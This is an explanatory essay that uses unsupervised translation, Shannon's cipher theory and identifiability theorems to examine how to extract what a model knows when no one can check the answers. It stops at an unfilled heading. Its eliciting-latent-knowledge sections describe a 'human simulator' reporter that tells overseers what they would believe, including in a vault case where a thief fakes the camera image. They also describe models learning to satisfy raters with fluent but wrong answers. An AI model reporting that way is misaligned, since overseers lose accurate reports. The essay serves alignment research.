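# What unsupervised machine translation shows about extracting knowledge from models without ground-truth labels

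## The problem: a model fluent in two languages whose translations no one can check

Unsupervised machine translation means learning to translate between two languages without any example translations. Most translation systems learn from parallel text, which is text paired with its translation, such as an English novel and its French edition lined up sentence by sentence. An unsupervised system gets only some English text and some French text, with no indication of which sentences match. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation for Understanding Animal Communication*, which analyzes mathematically how people might translate the calls of animals such as whales, describes this as working from two bodies of text "without a Rosetta stone".

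Researchers usually develop such systems on languages that many people can already translate, so they can score the results. They keep a trusted human translation, called the reference, out of the training data and compute BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how much the machine's word sequences overlap with the reference.

In 2020 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), considered a case with no reference translations. Suppose people have a lot of text in English and a lot in Klingon, an alien language, but nobody speaks both. Developers train a GPT-style language model on the mixture, and it becomes fluent in each. Christiano wrote that the model in some sense "knows" a lot about both languages, so it should be able to read a Klingon sentence and express the same idea in English. But it is unclear how developers could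 train it to do that, or how they could tell whether it had.

### Why fluency does not produce a translator

A language model learns by predicting the next word. It assigns a probability to every word that might follow a stretch of text, and training adjusts it to give more probability to the word that did follow. The model may come to represent the fact that a certain Klingon word names a small animal, because this helps it predict the verbs that tend to come after that word. It may represent small animals equally well in English. But the training objective doesn't reward connecting the two representations, because no document in the collection has a Klingon sentence followed by its English equivalent.

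Christiano also wanted more than sentence-for-sentence translation. Some Klingon concepts will have no English counterpart, and the model will often be uncertain. A good system would then explain the expression as well as it could. The explanation might be that a word seems to name an animal most Klingon speakers know, perhaps something like a frog, or that a phrase is an idiom for great uncertainty.

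The simplest approach is to type a Klingon sentence under a heading that promises accurate English translations and let the model continue the document. When a reader suggested this kind of prompting, Christiano answered that it would work only if the correct translation was reasonably likely to appear in the English text. At best, the model would predict what human researchers would conclude after studying Klingon, which could be much less than the model itself had learned.

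Human feedback is the standard way to shape a language model after its initial training. People compare two outputs, and further training makes outputs like the preferred one more likely. Here the raters compare two English explanations of a Klingon sentence, but they cannot read Klingon. They can still reward the explanation that reads better, but this selects for good English rather than accurate translation. A later commenter thought Christiano had overstated the difficulty. The commenter argued that feedback adds little to translation ability beyond what good prompting draws out, and that feedback on languages people do know, such as English and Chinese, might carry over to others by teaching the model to flag its uncertainty. That may well be right, but nobody could check whether it had carried over to Klingon.

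Debate is a more elaborate proposal, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. It is supposed to help by letting the debaters break a hard question into smaller ones until the judge can settle one directly. Christiano's example was a dispute over whether "qapla" means great success or minor success. The debaters could cite passages that contain the word, but each is weak evidence, and the answer depends on an average over very many of them. To use a passage, they would also have to agree on what the rest of it means, which may be no easier than the original dispute. A competent translator may also be unable to argue the case at all, just as someone who speaks Spanish and English can't list the documents and conversations that gave them their sense of a particular word.

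A reader proposed a debate in which each side submits a whole dictionary, the judge draws a random Klingon passage, and the more helpful dictionary wins. Christiano objected to the resources needed to run such contests many times, and pointed out that a person with only a Spanish–English dictionary is a mediocre translator. He preferred a model that answers questions about meaning, and he wanted to measure its helpfulness by how well a person using the model could predict the next word.

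### What existing methods leave out

Methods for unsupervised translation already worked in 2020. Many begin with a warm start, which is a rough but useful initial dictionary, model or set of training examples. The warm start often comes from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words that appear near it in text. The system then improves by enforcing round-trip consistency, meaning that translating something and then translating it back should return the original.

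Christiano had three complaints. First, as far as he knew, these methods could not lead to a model that describes its own uncertainty or explains a hard-to-translate expression to a user. Second, he saw no real reason to expect them to use everything the model had learned, or to keep working as models grew. Third, they were tricks for translation, and he wanted something that would extend to harder problems. The second complaint is the one that can be measured, but he offered only his impression that the methods, though impressive, lagged behind the understanding already in the models.

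The "qapla" example also shows that a translator can pass the round-trip test every time with two errors that cancel out. Suppose it translates the Klingon for "minor success" as "great success", and translates "great success" back into the Klingon for "minor success". Other evidence in the texts might rule this translator out. If the available data rule out every mapping except the correct one, the correct mapping is called identifiable. But when two Klingon words appear in almost the same contexts, swapping their meanings may change almost nothing that a program could measure. For simplified languages, mathematicians have proved some results about when unpaired text is enough to identify the correct mapping.

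### A helper that explains Klingon

Christiano called his own suggestion a "vague hope". While developers train the main model on Klingon, they also train a helper model to explain Klingon phrases in English. From time to time they show a person a Klingon passage and ask which word comes next. The person doesn't know Klingon and must rely on the helper. The developers then train the helper to improve the person's guesses. Finally, a person uses the helper to judge proposed translations, and the developers use those judgements to train a translator.

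This approach is attractive because anyone can check the next word. The person never has to know whether an explanation is true, only whether it led to a good guess.

This applies a more general scheme that Christiano called learning the prior. A prior, roughly, is what one finds plausible before seeing the data. *Notes on Learning the Prior* traces the scheme to his argument that a neural network fitted to data in the ordinary way starts from the wrong prior, and that this is a safety issue. Call the background material Z; for Klingon it would be an enormous glossary and grammar. Let x be a passage and y the word that follows it. The scheme looks for the Z that maximises

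log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over all the examples. The first term measures how believable a person finds Z on its face. The second measures how well a person who takes Z on trust predicts the data. No one could make billions of such judgements, so neural networks learn to imitate them. Z itself might run to trillions of words, in which case a further model would have to stand in for it and produce pieces on demand.

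Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, gave a simpler example in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, in which people want to classify photographs of dogs by breed. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some in the new photographs are standing on grass. The description "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" fits the labelled photographs perfectly, but so does a rule that calls anything a husky if the bottom half of the picture is mostly white. A neural network may learn either rule, whereas a person would prefer the first, and the Prior(Z) term is meant to supply that preference.

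One reply to the Klingon proposal raised the same problem. Suppose the Klingon text is a list of fruit and the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could simply give the next word, or it could falsely claim that the passage discusses a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Either way, the person guesses correctly without learning what the passage means. Another commenter thought that having a person make the predictions would help a good deal, since wrong meanings should eventually lead to wrong guesses, but doubted that this would provide enough correction. That doubt seems justified, because prediction exposes an error only when the error changes a guess, and swapping "great" and "minor" throughout a glossary might change very few guesses.

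Christiano had already conceded the main point, that the scheme depends on having the correct prior over helpers. Without it, the helper could be just another copy of the Klingon model, as opaque as the first. He knew of no credible way to represent and manipulate a prior over complicated programs. In the discussion afterwards he was a little more hopeful about translation, where a crude prior might be enough, such as the expectation that a helper should mostly explain what terms mean, without strong assumptions about which meanings are more likely. This suggests that translation is one of the easier cases, which matters for anyone who wants to reason from it to other problems.

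### From Klingon to eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano used Klingon to illustrate a broader problem, in which the only justification for a model's intuitions is that they fit the data. The model represents the meaning of a phrase only as part of a very complex hypothesis that the text supported. He expected such cases to become common. If a model reports an intuition that a business plan will make a lot of money, its user can either trust it blindly or ignore it and risk falling behind competitors who trust such intuitions. Hiring better experts helps only while some human has the relevant knowledge, and models that learn from their own searches and experiments will learn things that no human knows.

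In another 2020 essay, he called such information inaccessible. He informally defines information as accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check goes on to report it correctly without further help. Alice's thoughts are inaccessible even if a model uses a detailed representation of them to predict what she will say next, which people can check. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the challenge with a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately forecasts the planets' positions many days ahead. They can check each forecast against the sky, but they don't learn what regularity the network has found.

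*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the usual name to the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worked for or with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation whose announcement described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Described this way, the problem is again one of translation, with one of the two languages now internal to a machine.

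The report's example is a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault, using a predictor that takes a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the security camera will show. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some of those end with a thief tampering with the camera, so that the forecast shows the diamond in place even though it is gone. To forecast that image correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully on the hard ones.

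Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's computation that represents the diamond's location and translates it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the forecast video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two agree on every training case, so they receive the same score and training does not favor either one. If the people who supply the answers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes. The reporters' answers differ only when the video misleads the human, and those are the cases that matter. In the Klingon setting, a human simulator would be a system that gives whatever translation an English speaker would find convincing.

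Much of the report looks for other ways to favour the direct translator. The direct translator might be simpler, since it need only specify where each human concept sits in the predictor, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, the translation can grow more and more complicated while the model of a person stays the same size. Preferring the faster reporter has a similar problem. The report also considers checking answers against one another across many situations, which is the proposal most similar to round-trip consistency. It tentatively argues that a reporter could always find some false story that passes, since otherwise the checks alone would settle the truth, but it calls this argument "very far from watertight". The question is less speculative for translation, because researchers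 can try a consistency requirement and then check the results against a reference translation.

The paper does not define knowledge formally, but it offers informal signs of it. An especially useful one here is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks a fact in the world, and this tracking is part of the reason the model performs well. "The model knows that the word names an animal" can then mean that something inside the model varies with whether a word names an animal, and that its predictions of Klingon would be worse without it. This makes no claim about a mind. Researchers can look for such a feature without asking the model anything, by examining its activations, the lists of numbers that make up its internal state at each point while it processes an input.

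Looking inside the model does not remove the ambiguity, though. Someone who finds a neuron that responds to the diamond must still determine whether it represents the diamond's presence or a human's belief that the diamond is there. Unsupervised elicitation, which tries to draw out a model's own judgements without correct labels for the task, has the same problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports the objection that such methods often fail to find knowledge because many other features are salient, meaning that they stand out strongly in the model's representation. The tone of a statement, or the likelihood that people believe it, might stand out more than its truth.

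The general problem remains open. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for algorithms to solve it, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, then kept working on the problem. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post about resuming leadership of the organisation, Christiano describes a plan to explain mechanistically how networks produce their behaviour and to use those explanations to predict how a model will act in new conditions. He sees about a 10% chance of achieving the most ambitious version before broadly superhuman AI makes the researchers' labour obsolete.

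### Three explanations for a success

Christiano's 2021 follow-up, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, proposed studying the problem with languages that people do speak. Bilingual speakers would take a model trained on a lot of English and French and teach it to answer English questions about French grammar and the definitions of French words, but withhold what they know about tone. On questions about tone, training would reward only plausible answers. For example, if the question is whether an author is angry or sad, a rater who knows no French can still reject an answer that gives the French word for "angry". The bilingual speakers would then check the model's answers about tone. Accurate answers would show that the model reports something it was never taught to report, while fluent but wrong answers would show that it has learned to satisfy the raters.

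His biggest worry about this experiment was that it might succeed too easily. The text that language models train on already contains something close to honest answers to questions about French, but nothing close to convincing nonsense about it. A good result could therefore come from that text and disappear on tasks that no human has ever written about. He suggested also trying a different domain, such as a model that plays the video game StarCraft and has read nothing about it.

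The worry applies to every success in unsupervised translation. When a system translates well without parallel text, at least three things could explain why.

One is a structural prior, an assumption about how the two sides correspond that is built into the method or its data and helps pick out the right mapping. For instance, the assumption might be that words relate to one another in much the same pattern in every language. Where that holds, a program can match two vocabularies by their patterns without using the words' meanings.

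Training data can also contain hidden supervision, which is information about the right answers that no one noticed. English and French texts share numerals and many names. Large collections of internet text also contain bilingual pages, dictionaries, and translations into related third languages, and training a language model takes so much text that removing every trace of these is very hard. A system that learned from such traces had some supervision, even if it was incomplete.

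The remaining candidate is latent understanding, a representation of meaning that the model has already learned and the method only has to read out. Christiano supposed that the Klingon model had this understanding. Testing whether language models learn to translate this way from truly separate texts requires controlled experiments.

Hidden supervision cannot help with knowledge that nobody can label, because answers that no human has cannot have leaked into the data. A structural prior would help only if there were reason to believe that the same assumption holds between a machine's representations and human concepts. Latent understanding is the most encouraging of the three, though one would still have to show that the method reads out the model's own judgement and not its representation of what people would say.

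An experimenter can test these three explanations by removing one ingredient at a time and checking whether the translations are still good. To test for hidden supervision, they can strip out numerals and bilingual pages and train again. To test for a structural prior, they can choose languages or subject matter for which the assumption fails. To test for latent understanding, they can run the same method on a model that never had the chance to learn what the texts mean. If the translations become much worse, the missing ingredient was necessary. If they remain good, this suggests the ingredient was unnecessary, but the evidence is weaker because the removal may have been incomplete. Two ingredients may also each have been enough alone, in which case removing either one changes nothing even though both contributed.

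## What can be proved: when unpaired texts determine a translation

A codebreaker who intercepts an enciphered English message is working from unpaired text: they have the message and plenty of ordinary English, but no enciphered sentence with its plain version beside it. In a simple substitution cipher, the sender replaces every A with some letter, every B with another, and so on. The key is a reordering of the alphabet, and there are 26! of these (26 × 25 × 24 × ... × 1), or about 4 × 10²⁶. In principle, the codebreaker can try every key and see which ones produce English. A great many keys will do so for a three-letter message, but only the right one will for a message that fills a page.

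In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, estimated how long a message must be before only one key remains plausible. He called this length the unicity distance. For ordinary ciphers it is roughly

H(K) / D,

where H(K) is the size of the key and D is the redundancy of the language per letter, both in bits. One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Picking out one of 26! equally likely keys takes log₂(26!), or about 88 bits. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂(26), or about 4.7 bits. But English letters are partly predictable, as u is after q, and a common estimate is that each carries only about 1.5 bits. The other 3.2 bits are redundancy, so the unicity distance is about 88 / 3.2, or 28 letters. Each extra letter cuts the number of keys that still produce English by a factor of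 about nine, and after 28 letters about one is left.

Shannon used a lower figure for redundancy, about 2.3 bits, which would give 38 letters. But a short message does not contain every letter of the alphabet, so part of the key makes no difference to it. Allowing for this gave him about 27. This was consistent with experience of real cryptograms, where 30 letters nearly always had a single solution, while for 20 it was usually easy to find several. Douglas Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* assumes that English is 75% redundant, which gives about 25.

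Shannon also used the unicity distance to judge claimed decipherments, such as the hidden messages some readers had found in Shakespeare. A solution is trustworthy if its key makes sense of a text much longer than this distance. If the text is shorter than the distance, many other keys would have worked too.

The distance measures how much evidence a codebreaker needs, not how much work it takes to find the key. At one key per microsecond, a machine trying keys one by one would need about 6 × 10¹² years on average to reach the right one. Codebreakers succeed because they can test part of a key at a time, for instance by checking whether a guess about one letter fits that letter's frequency. If every test halved the number of remaining keys, 88 tests would be enough to find the right one.

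The calculation also assumes that the codebreaker knows roughly how likely each plain message is. Shannon thought this reasonable for most practical ciphers, where only extreme errors in the probabilities matter. But he wrote that the probabilities for messages between Martian invaders would be "so uncertain as to be devoid of significance". Klingon is closer to the Martian case, because nobody knows in advance what Klingon speakers talk about.

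### From keys to translators

The whale paper from the previous section extends this kind of analysis to languages. In its later version, *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues first define a correct translation. They imagine a mermaid fluent in both English and the language of sperm whales, whose translations define the true translator, f*. Where English has no words for something, such as what a whale perceives by sonar, she might translate it as "(something about echolocation)". The error of any other translator is the fraction of source texts that it translates differently from the mermaid.

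A program searches a family of candidate translators, written Θ. In the main version of the theory, each candidate gives different translations to different source texts, so no information is lost. The program also has a prior, ρ, which assigns a probability to every possible English output according to how plausible it is. Given source texts x₁ to xₘ, the program picks the candidate f that maximises

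Σ log ρ(f(xᵢ)),

the total log-probability of its translations. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. The candidate translator plays the part of Shannon's key, and the prior plays the part of the codebreaker's knowledge of English.

The prior need not match ordinary English text, which matters because whales don't talk about the same things as people. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest obtaining a prior by giving a language model a suitable opening. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, rated "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times as likely as the same sentence about a giant squid. After the words "A sperm whale said:", it rated the squid sentence more than 5,000 times as likely as the cheeseburger one. Such a prior can also expose consistent mistakes. A translator that always turns "reef" into "ocean basin" will eventually produce an implausible text, such as one that places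 many sea turtles at the ocean basin. GPT-3 rated a short text with this error about a thousandth as likely as the correct version, presumably because sea turtles do not live there.

The paper's example uses Welsh and English sentences about what eats what. The English sentences are "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (tiny shrimp-like animals). The Welsh ones are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". A reader who knows no Welsh can work them out. "Bwytaodd" appears in every sentence, as does "eat". "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and only "sharks" does that in English. "Eog" is the only other animal that appears with "siarc", and salmon is the only other one that appears with sharks, so "eog" should be salmon. The English salmon eat only herring, so "bennog" should be herring. There are 24 ways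 to assign the three Welsh animals to different English ones, and only this one turns all three Welsh sentences into sentences on the English list.

The answer depends heavily on the sentence about cannibal sharks. The Welsh vocabulary names three animals in the food chain, siarc, eog and bennog, and the English vocabulary names four. If neither language contains the cannibal sentence, the Welsh chain could mean shark, salmon and herring, or salmon, herring and mysidacea. Both translations are plausible, and repeating the same sentences would not help to choose between them.

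### How much error remains

To see how often such ambiguities arise, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse two simplified models of language. The knowledge-graph model generalises the fish example. English has n nouns, and each possible sentence "A eats B" is plausible with probability p. The source language has words for r of those nouns. With probability α, each of its possible sentences has the same status as its English counterpart, and otherwise a fresh random draw decides. So α measures how far the two languages agree about the world, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. If the program sees m source sentences, then with at least 99% probability its error is at most a constant times

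log n / (α² p r) + (1/α) √(r log n / m).

The second term shrinks as the program sees more sentences. The first does not contain m, so it remains even with unlimited data. The product p × r is the average number of things each source animal eats, a rough measure of the language's complexity. The paper's introduction instead uses the average for the English graph, but the formal theorem uses the source language's r, and the two averages differ a lot when the source vocabulary is small.

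The first term comes from comparing the true translator's expected advantage with what a wrong candidate could gain by chance. Suppose a wrong candidate mistranslates A of the source language's sentences. A mistranslated sentence is implausible with probability 1 − p, while a correctly translated one is implausible with the smaller probability (1 − α)(1 − p). Over these A sentences, the true translator is therefore expected to produce α(1 − p)A fewer implausible translations. The best of all the wrong candidates can close a gap of about √(A log|Θ|) by chance, where |Θ| is the number of candidates. The true translator therefore scores better once A is larger than about log|Θ| / α². Each of r words has up to n possible meanings, so log|Θ| is about r log n. The source language has about p r² sentences, and dividing the threshold for A by this number gives the first term of the bound. A richer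 language helps because the number of sentences grows with the square of the vocabulary, while the information needed to specify a dictionary grows only a little faster than the vocabulary itself.

The second model assumes no structure in the source language at all. It assumes only that some texts are nonsense in any language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", and that a fraction α of all texts, chosen at random, fall into this group. Goldwasser and colleagues call this common nonsense. If the source language has |T| texts before the nonsense is taken out, the error is at most a constant times

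log|Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|)).

A candidate that is wrong on a fraction ε of texts has a chance of about αε of translating any given text into nonsense, which rules it out. It passes m texts with probability of about e^(−αεm). With |Θ| candidates, at least one bad candidate will probably pass unless αεm is larger than log|Θ|. Even with unlimited data, an error of log|Θ| / (α|T|) remains, because the program has nothing left to learn once it has seen every source text. The paper also proves that, for some families of translators of the same size, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

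With labelled examples, the standard bound is log|Θ| / m. Working without labels therefore requires about 1/α times as much data and leaves an error floor. If one text in a hundred is nonsense, the program needs roughly a hundred times as many texts, which is manageable when unpaired text is easy to collect. These bounds, like Shannon's, do not cover how long the search would take.

The experiments accompanying the theorems use random artificial languages. For the knowledge-graph model, Goldwasser and colleagues used ten target words, included each possible sentence with probability one half, and searched every candidate translation by brute force, about 3.6 million of them for nine source words. Averaged over twenty runs, error fell as the program saw more sentences and as agreement rose. With agreement fixed at 0.5, larger source vocabularies also led to better translations. These results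 support the trend but not the size of the bound. For nine source words, complete agreement and a 99% guarantee, the first term in the formal theorem is about 171, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The experiment on common nonsense started with 100,000 random translators of 100,000 source texts, one of which was designated the true translator, and eliminated candidates as their outputs turned out to be nonsense. More nonsense and more samples both reduced the average error of the remaining candidates. But a random translator is wrong on almost every text, so it is easy to eliminate. If half of all texts are nonsense, 17 samples would be enough to eliminate nearly all of the candidates. The experiment doesn't include a candidate that translates everything correctly except "great" and "minor", which is the kind of mistake Christiano worried about.

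### What the bounds assume

Both theorems assume that the true translator belongs to the family Θ. If it doesn't, the program still returns the most plausible candidate, and it may be impossible to tell from the score that the true translator is missing.

The family must also be small relative to the language. Specifying a word-by-word translator with a vocabulary of 100,000 words takes about 1.5 million bits, compared with 88 for a substitution key, and a large collection of text could supply that much information. But if the family contains every one-to-one function from source texts to English texts, specifying one takes more information than the whole language contains, and the bound rises above 1. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that realistic translators are fairly small. A translator doesn't need to encode the fact that calves nurse from their mothers, whereas a model that writes convincing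 text does. One leading multilingual translation system had 5 billion parameters when GPT-3 had 175 billion.

Both models also make a less obvious assumption, that chance decides which sentences are plausible after the family of candidates is fixed. A wrong candidate can therefore fit the facts only by luck. The paper explains why this order matters for a simpler, tree-shaped model of language. An adversary who already knew the plausible texts could choose a relabelling that shuffles them among themselves, and every translation would then be wrong but as plausible as the correct one. Real languages have no such adversary, but they do have patterns that random graphs almost never have, such as pairs of opposites used in parallel ways.

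A more general theorem in an appendix to the paper does not need this randomness. It defines a plausible ambiguity as a candidate for which at most a small fraction γ of translations are impossible. For example, a translator that swaps "left" and "right" throughout qualifies if the swap rarely produces an impossible sentence. After about log|Θ| / γ texts, the program's choice is very likely to be no worse than the worst of these ambiguities. So unpaired text can narrow the choice down to the plausible ambiguities, but choosing among them requires some form of supervision.

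### Translators that no such test can separate

Sometimes several translations fit the unpaired texts equally well. Suppose the English text gives the rules of a game, each stated equally often: rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. A foreign text has three sentences about the same game, and its word for "beats" is known: ka beats lo, lo beats mi, and mi beats ka. The correct translation of ka is rock, lo is scissors, and mi is paper.

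| Translator | ka | lo | mi | Translations of the three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | rock | scissors | paper | Rock beats scissors; scissors beats paper; paper beats rock |
| Shifted once | scissors | paper | rock | Scissors beats paper; paper beats rock; rock beats scissors |
| Shifted twice | paper | rock | scissors | Paper beats rock; rock beats scissors; scissors beats paper |
| Reversed | rock | paper | scissors | Rock beats paper; paper beats scissors; scissors beats rock |

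The reversed translator is clearly wrong, since none of its sentences is a rule of the game. The two shifted translators get every word wrong, but they produce exactly the English text, at the right frequencies. They also pass every round-trip test. For example, the translator shifted once turns ka into "scissors", and its inverse turns "scissors" back into ka.

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, prove the general result. They studied CycleGAN, a method that uses round-trip consistency to learn to turn one kind of image into another from unmatched collections. Let G be a perfect translator from the source to the target, and F a perfect translator back. Let φ be a relabelling of the source such that relabelled source text has exactly the same distribution as the original. Let G′ be a new forward translator that applies φ and then G,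 and let F′ be a new backward translator that applies F and then undoes φ.

φ and its inverse both leave the distribution of source text unchanged, so the outputs of G′ and F′ have the right distributions. A round trip from the source applies φ, then G, then F, and then undoes φ. F cancels G, and the last step cancels φ, so the original text returns. A round trip from the target applies F, undoes φ, applies φ again and then applies G, which also returns the original text. So if G and F score perfectly, G′ and F′ do too.

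Moriakov and colleagues also prove the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such relabelling. The number of perfect translators therefore equals the number of symmetries of the source, counting the one that changes nothing. The rock-paper-scissors text has three symmetries, so the table lists three perfect translators.

A test could still separate them by comparing each source text with its own translation, perhaps for shared names or similar spelling. But it would be using information beyond the two separate bodies of text, either as a structural prior or as hidden supervision. A single extra rule could also break the symmetry, as the cannibal sharks did, as long as it appeared in both languages.

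Shannon had found the same condition in ciphers. A codebreaker learns nothing about the key from any amount of ciphertext if switching from one key to another only exchanges messages of equal probability. This happens with a substitution cipher on an artificial language whose letters are all equally common and occur independently of one another.

He also worked out the probabilities for a language with only two letters, 0 and 1, and a cipher that either swaps them or leaves them unchanged. By his formulas, identifying the key takes much more text when the two letters are almost equally common. If 0 makes up a third of the plain text, about 20 letters are enough on average to favour the right key by 100 to 1. If 0 makes up 49%, it takes about 5,800 letters, and a codebreaker who believed the figure was 51% would become more and more confident of the wrong key. Christiano's "great success"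 and "minor success" could be hard to tell apart for the same reason, since a slight difference in how two phrases are used helps only if it is larger than the difference in what the two groups of speakers talk about.

How common exact symmetries are depends on what is being translated. *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) proves that nearly every continuous distribution has at least one. A bell curve is unchanged by reflection about its mean, and a round one in higher dimensions is also unchanged by any rotation. Because of such symmetries, several standard methods changed a 7 into a different digit when translating handwritten digits into rotated ones. The proof does not apply directly to text, which is made of discrete symbols. For purely discrete data, Moriakov and colleagues' condition for a symmetry is that two outcomes have exactly the same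 probability. Two equally common sentences are enough if the translator can treat each sentence separately. If it must translate word by word, swapping words must preserve the probability of every sentence that contains them. This is much harder to satisfy, so restricting the family of translators also helps by making symmetries rarer.

### Quine, Putnam and the appeal to simplicity

The philosopher W. V. Quine discussed a similar case in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage of a rabbit" would fit the occasion just as well. The linguist can't settle the meaning by pointing, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as before requires a translation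 of "same", and the linguist can adjust that translation to fit any of these readings.

Quine's linguist has much more evidence than unpaired text, since they can see what is happening as people speak and can ask questions. Quine's conclusion is also more radical. In the symmetry theorem, a true translator exists, but the data don't determine which one it is. Quine held that if two translation manuals fit everything speakers are disposed to say, there is no further fact about which is right. Noam Chomsky objected that this is just the ordinary gap between evidence and theory, which also exists in physics. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the dispute by assuming that the mermaid exists, though they mention the puzzle of two beings who converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

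In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam showed how to reinterpret "a cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, while the sentence stays true in exactly the same circumstances. He shuffled the objects and reinterpreted every predicate to match, so this permutation argument works even if the world has no symmetry. It is less of a threat to translation from text to text, because "cat" would still be the right translation of the French "chat" if both words referred to cherries.

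David Lewis replied in 1984 that some interpretations are better because they assign more natural properties to words. Being a cat, for example, is a more natural property than the one Putnam's reinterpretation assigns to "cat". Putnam had already argued that any such condition on interpretations is only more theory, which one can also reinterpret. Lewis answered that the condition restricts which interpretations are correct, whether or not anyone has stated it.

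A preference for simple translators plays a similar role in machine learning. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) suggests that simple image-translation methods may produce sensible results because they implicitly favour mappings that change each item as little as possible. *Multi-domain image generation and translation with identifiability guarantees* also derives its guarantees from the assumption that little changes between domains. Such a preference can choose among translators that fit equally well, but we can't tell from the data whether it is the right preference. It would not help in rock-paper-scissors, because the true translator and the two shifted ones are equally simple.

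### Extra information that makes the answer unique

Since 2024, several results have identified how much extra information would be enough to determine a translation. Shrestha and Fu divide each collection into matching groups, for example by sorting both photographs and cartoons into people with dark hair and people with fair hair. They then require a single translator to match every pair of groups. Reflecting a bell curve about its mean leaves it unchanged, but the same reflection moves a bell curve with a different mean, so adding a second group can rule the reflection out. They prove that if the groups are diverse enough, only the true translator remains. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) extends the guarantee to methods that transform one distribution into another gradually, which matters to biologists studying the intermediate stages of a cell's development.

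These methods don't need matched pairs, but every item needs a group label that means the same thing on both sides. The 2024 paper suggests getting labels from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images with captions. This is practical for pictures, but the captions are a form of supervision. To translate Klingon this way, someone would have to label passages by topic, such as weather, before they could read any of them.

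Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, need only one matched pair, but they assume sparsity, meaning that each input feature influences only some of the output features, in a pattern that distinguishes it from the other inputs. Their method looks for the invertible translator with the fewest such influences that matches the target distribution and translates the known pair correctly. In the proof, sparsity leaves only translators that rearrange the features or transform them one at a time. Matching the distributions reduces these to a finite number. A randomly chosen pair then rules out all the wrong ones with probability one, because each agrees with the correct translator at so few points that a random pair almost never falls on one. They report that, in practice, up to ten pairs usually give sensible results for images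 of 128 by 128 pixels.

One matched pair would also be enough in the rock-paper-scissors example, since knowing that ka means rock fixes the other two words. But in natural language, a translator that swaps only "great" and "minor" is correct on every sentence that contains neither word, so most matched pairs would not reveal the swap. Supervision would have to include sentences with at least one of those words, and someone would need to know to include them.

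### A map from internal states to English

For a language model, the source texts would be its internal states, and the candidates would be ways of turning those states into English. The theorems would apply only if a correct map exists and is among the candidates. Some states may have no English counterpart, and a vague placeholder like the mermaid's "(something about echolocation)" would be a poor answer to a specific question, such as one about a business plan.

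The map must also be small relative to the variety of states. Even a linear map between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions, stored at 16 bits per number, takes about 268 million bits. That size might be manageable, since researchers can make a model produce as many states as they like. But internal states are lists of numbers that can vary almost continuously, so exact or approximate symmetries are a more serious concern than they are for text. Researchers who run experiments with hidden labels have to deal with one such symmetry, the exchange of "true" and "false".

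The prior is harder to justify. Goldwasser and colleagues require that it never give a correct translation zero probability, and their method identifies the true translator only if the prior rates correct translations as more plausible, on the whole, than incorrect ones. A prior learned from human writing reflects what people find plausible. If a model has learned something true that people would dismiss, the prior gives the correct translation a low score, and the method may choose a more conventional one instead. This makes the method least reliable for such knowledge, which would be the most valuable to extract.

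Requiring the map to lose no information would rule out the previous section's human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. The simulator gives the same report whether the diamond is safe or a thief has faked the camera image, so its report loses the difference between the two. But any readable English account of millions of numbers has to leave most of them out. The lossy version of the theory balances how plausible a translation is against how well one could reconstruct the original from it. If plausibility counts for too much, the program translates everything as the most likely sentence, perhaps "Hello". Even with less weight on plausibility, a human simulator could do well, because its reports are plausible and preserve a good deal of information.

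People could supply matched pairs from cases they understand, such as a vault where they can see that the diamond is there. The 2026 theorem would apply only if at least one of those pairs came from a case where the rival maps disagree. In the vault example, the direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when the video misleads people, and then nobody can supply the pair.

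## Benchmark tests: matching two sets of word vectors

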